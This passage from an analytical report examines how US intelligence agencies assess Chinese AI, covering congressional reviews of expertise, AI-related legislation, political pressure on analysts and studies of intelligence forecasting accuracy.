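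Kent Harrington, a former CIA analyst, argued in a Project Syndicate commentary that the 2023 edition left out too much about China's domestic political problems, which also affect the rest of the world. Harrington agreed with its attention to the country's military, economic and technological advances. The foreword to the 2022 edition, the closest thing to an official reply, had already presented this omission as deliberate. The criticism also applies to ODNI's passages on AI, which don't discuss whether censorship and political control slow Chinese developers down.

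### Technical expertise

In May 2019 the House Intelligence Committee began reviewing U.S. intelligence agencies' work on China. Its staff interviewed intelligence officers for hundreds of hours, read thousands of assessments and visited the facilities of more than a dozen agencies. In September 2020 the committee released a partly redacted summary of the resulting report, *The China Deep Dive* (Sewell, 2020, *U.S. Intelligence Community Ill-Prepared to Respond to China, Bipartisan House Report Finds*).

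The committee's central finding was that the agencies had "not sufficiently adapted" to a rising China and to changes in technology. It thought the long campaign against terrorism had made older intelligence work a secondary priority. Redactions removed crucial words from its finding on expertise, so the public text doesn't show how much "familiarity and expertise on China issues" there is.

The committee recommended that the agencies hire more technologists and other specialists as analysts, and let them specialise narrowly without hurting their chances of promotion. It also recommended that the National Intelligence Council put the questions that matter most to policymakers ahead of those it can answer with high confidence. The size of the AI gap, for example, is important but hard to estimate with confidence.

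The committee also criticised compartmentation, which restricts each body of secret material to a short list of people. It found that this kept decision-makers from forming a shared understanding of China, and it asked the council to write at the lowest suitable level of classification. But its review covered all work on China, not just AI, and finished two years before ChatGPT came out.

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a group of 15 technologists, security officials, executives and academics, was blunter in 2021. Its *Chair and Vice Chair Letter* warned that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era", and its *Final Report Executive Summary* said the government was not organising or investing to win the technological competition. The commission wanted the intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025 and to automate many tasks fully by 2030,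 according to Chinascope, a site that follows Chinese affairs. It also proposed a corps of temporary technical staff for the government, according to VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*.

These proposals mostly concern how the government uses AI. An agency could be slow to adopt AI and still assess Chinese models well, although both require people who understand the technology.

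In *Leveraging Expertise from the Full U.S. S&T Ecosystem* (2022), the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, wrote that intelligence agencies have to understand technical advances around the world with limited research money and staff. They added that private companies lead the government in many fields, and that officials often have no better access to the results than ordinary customers or even foreign adversaries. For AI, this would mean that analysts often have to judge a new Chinese model by the same public tests everyone else uses.

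The government has people who understand AI. The Pentagon's 2025 report detailed Chinese companies' supplies of memory and chips, and CAISI runs demanding tests. But CAISI is outside the IC, so its testers don't necessarily help write the ATA. The September 2026 advisory on distillation gave impossible dates for several American models, which suggests that technical checking inside the agencies is uneven.

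### What Congress has done since

Most of the recent legislation also concerns the agencies' own use of AI. The intelligence authorisation act for 2026 became law in December 2025 as part of the U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). It requires the agencies to identify AI systems they could share and track how well their systems work, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Explanatory Statement on the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026*.

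The bills for 2027 would do more to build expertise. The Senate Intelligence Committee approved its version 14 to 3 in May 2026. Its *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) describes a three-year trial in which the NSA would help share threat information with frontier developers, and a fellowship that would send intelligence staff to work at technology companies. The House committee's bill would pay for wider access to frontier models, create a chief AI officer for the IC and strengthen the use of public information, according to the trade publication ExecutiveGov.

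One provision in a Senate bill could lead to more reports about foreign AI. At least 90 days before the Commerce Department licensed an export of advanced chips, chip-making machines or model weights, the DNI would have to send the president and Congress a report on the risks. The National Intelligence Council would prepare these reports, which the committee wants unclassified, with a classified annex if necessary. They would cover the buyer's export controls, dealings with China and likely uses of the technology. None of the bill's 11 AI sections would require the agencies to estimate how good China's AI is.

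### Political pressure

Political pressure on American analysts is a real concern. In May 2025 Gabbard dismissed the National Intelligence Council's acting chair and deputy, weeks after the council contradicted a White House claim about the Venezuelan government's control of a criminal gang. Her office said it was ending the politicisation of intelligence. The council prepares the ATA, so analysts working on the next edition knew about the dismissals.

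Political pressure could explain why AI-made disinformation faded from the 2026 edition, since Gabbard told the Senate that the assessment followed the president's priorities. It is a weaker explanation for why ODNI published no estimate of the gap between US and foreign AI under presidents of either party. Presidents of both parties had reasons to want one, because a wide gap would make their policies look successful and a narrow gap would support tougher export controls.

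Congress has taken some precautions. The 2026 act requires certain agencies to survey their analysts about objectivity, and the Senate Intelligence Committee, in its statement, tells them to report the results to Congress. The Senate's 2027 bill would write the analytic standards of Directive 203 into law, so the DNI could no longer abolish them simply by changing a directive.

Outside critics disagree about which way the assessments lean. *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong* (Montgomery and Yang, 2026), a review in the National Interest, faulted the 2026 edition for hedging. It argued that the edition underestimates adversaries, and that they are counting on the United States to keep doing so. Montgomery and Yang work at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank that favours a hard line against those adversaries. They approved of the technology section,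 however, for treating AI and quantum computing as ways for adversaries to make their operations more powerful.

Beijing makes the opposite complaint. When the 2025 edition came out, Liu Pengyu, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington, said the United States had long "hyped up" the threat from China to justify US military dominance, according to StratNews Global. Leaving out weaknesses can exaggerate a threat, and ODNI described China's 2030 goal in sharper terms than China's published plan did. But ODNI's few claims about the quality of Chinese AI have held up where outsiders could test them.

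ODNI doesn't seem to have answered either complaint directly. On the web page for the 2022 edition, it described its work as "nuanced, independent, and unvarnished", but this is a stated aim, not evidence that it succeeds. Opposite complaints don't show that the assessments are balanced either, because the same edition could understate Chinese cyber operations and overstate Chinese ambitions.

### How well do analysts forecast in private?

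Analysts who write vaguely in public may still forecast well in private. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) provides the best evidence. It scored 1,514 forecasts by 15 Canadian government analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa from March 2005 to December 2011. In internal drafts, the analysts gave each forecast a numerical probability, such as a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to start a war within six months. Two experts from outside the analysts' division then recorded what had happened.

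The results were very good. In 94 percent of cases, the event happened when the analysts had put it above 50 percent and didn't happen when they had put it at 50 percent or below. Their average Brier score was 0.074, far better than a coin flip's 0.25. The researchers split the score into three parts:

0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016 = 0.074.

The analysts would have scored 0.240 if they had given every event the same probability, equal to the share of all the events that happened. Telling likely events from unlikely ones improved that score by 0.182, or 76 percent. In an earlier study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, the best political forecasters improved theirs by about 20 percent. The analysts also incurred a small penalty of 0.016 because their probabilities didn't match how often the events occurred.

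Most of that penalty came from too much caution. The forecasts became more accurate when the researchers made them bolder, for example by changing 75 percent to 90 percent. The analysts were more cautious on questions that mattered more to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes suggested that people who must defend their work to several sceptical audiences learn to avoid overstatement. The analysts who write the ATA also have to satisfy Congress, the press and the public, which may be another reason for its vague wording.

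### Why the Canadian results don't carry over

Of 2,315 unconditional forecasts, the researchers could score only the 1,514 (65 percent) that were clear. About 16 percent had no numerical probability because the analysts had used words such as "could" or "might", and about a fifth of the rest had ambiguous outcomes. When the researchers assigned the vague forecasts a probability of 50 percent, the average score worsened only to 0.097, because clear forecasts greatly outnumbered vague ones. Clear forecasts are rare in the ATA's passages on AI.

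The Canadian analysts may also have had easier questions. *Judging political judgment* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2014) notes that 96 percent of the forecasts covered less than a year, and that more than half earned a score of 0 or 0.01, which requires being nearly certain and right. Tetlock and Mellers compared the task to forecasting the weather in Phoenix, which seldom changes. In their view, the study didn't show that intelligence analysts in general are well calibrated. ODNI's best-known date for Chinese AI is 2030, and the technology has changed much faster than most governments do.

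Forecasts can be good without numbers. In *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017), Mandel and Barnes examined 3,622 forecasts and scored 2,013 that used words such as "likely". These were also well calibrated and somewhat too cautious. But the researchers needed words they could turn into probabilities, and most of ODNI's sentences about Chinese AI don't contain such words.

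Readers who have to guess what probability a report implies tend to supply their own opinion. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports* discusses an experiment in which people estimated the probabilities that intelligence reports implied. Their estimates closely followed their personal forecasts, which made it doubtful that the estimates measured what the reports meant. Two readers of the phrase "most capable competitor" could likewise each keep the view they already held.

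It is also unclear whether American analysts forecast as well as the Canadians did. *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products* (Lehner, Michelson and Adelman, 2010) found that many people in the US agencies resisted scientific scoring and preferred critical reviews of past work. *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) said that most intelligence organisations still didn't track their accuracy.

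Officials choose which judgements to publish, so even an excellent classified record would be little help to someone who can read only the public text.
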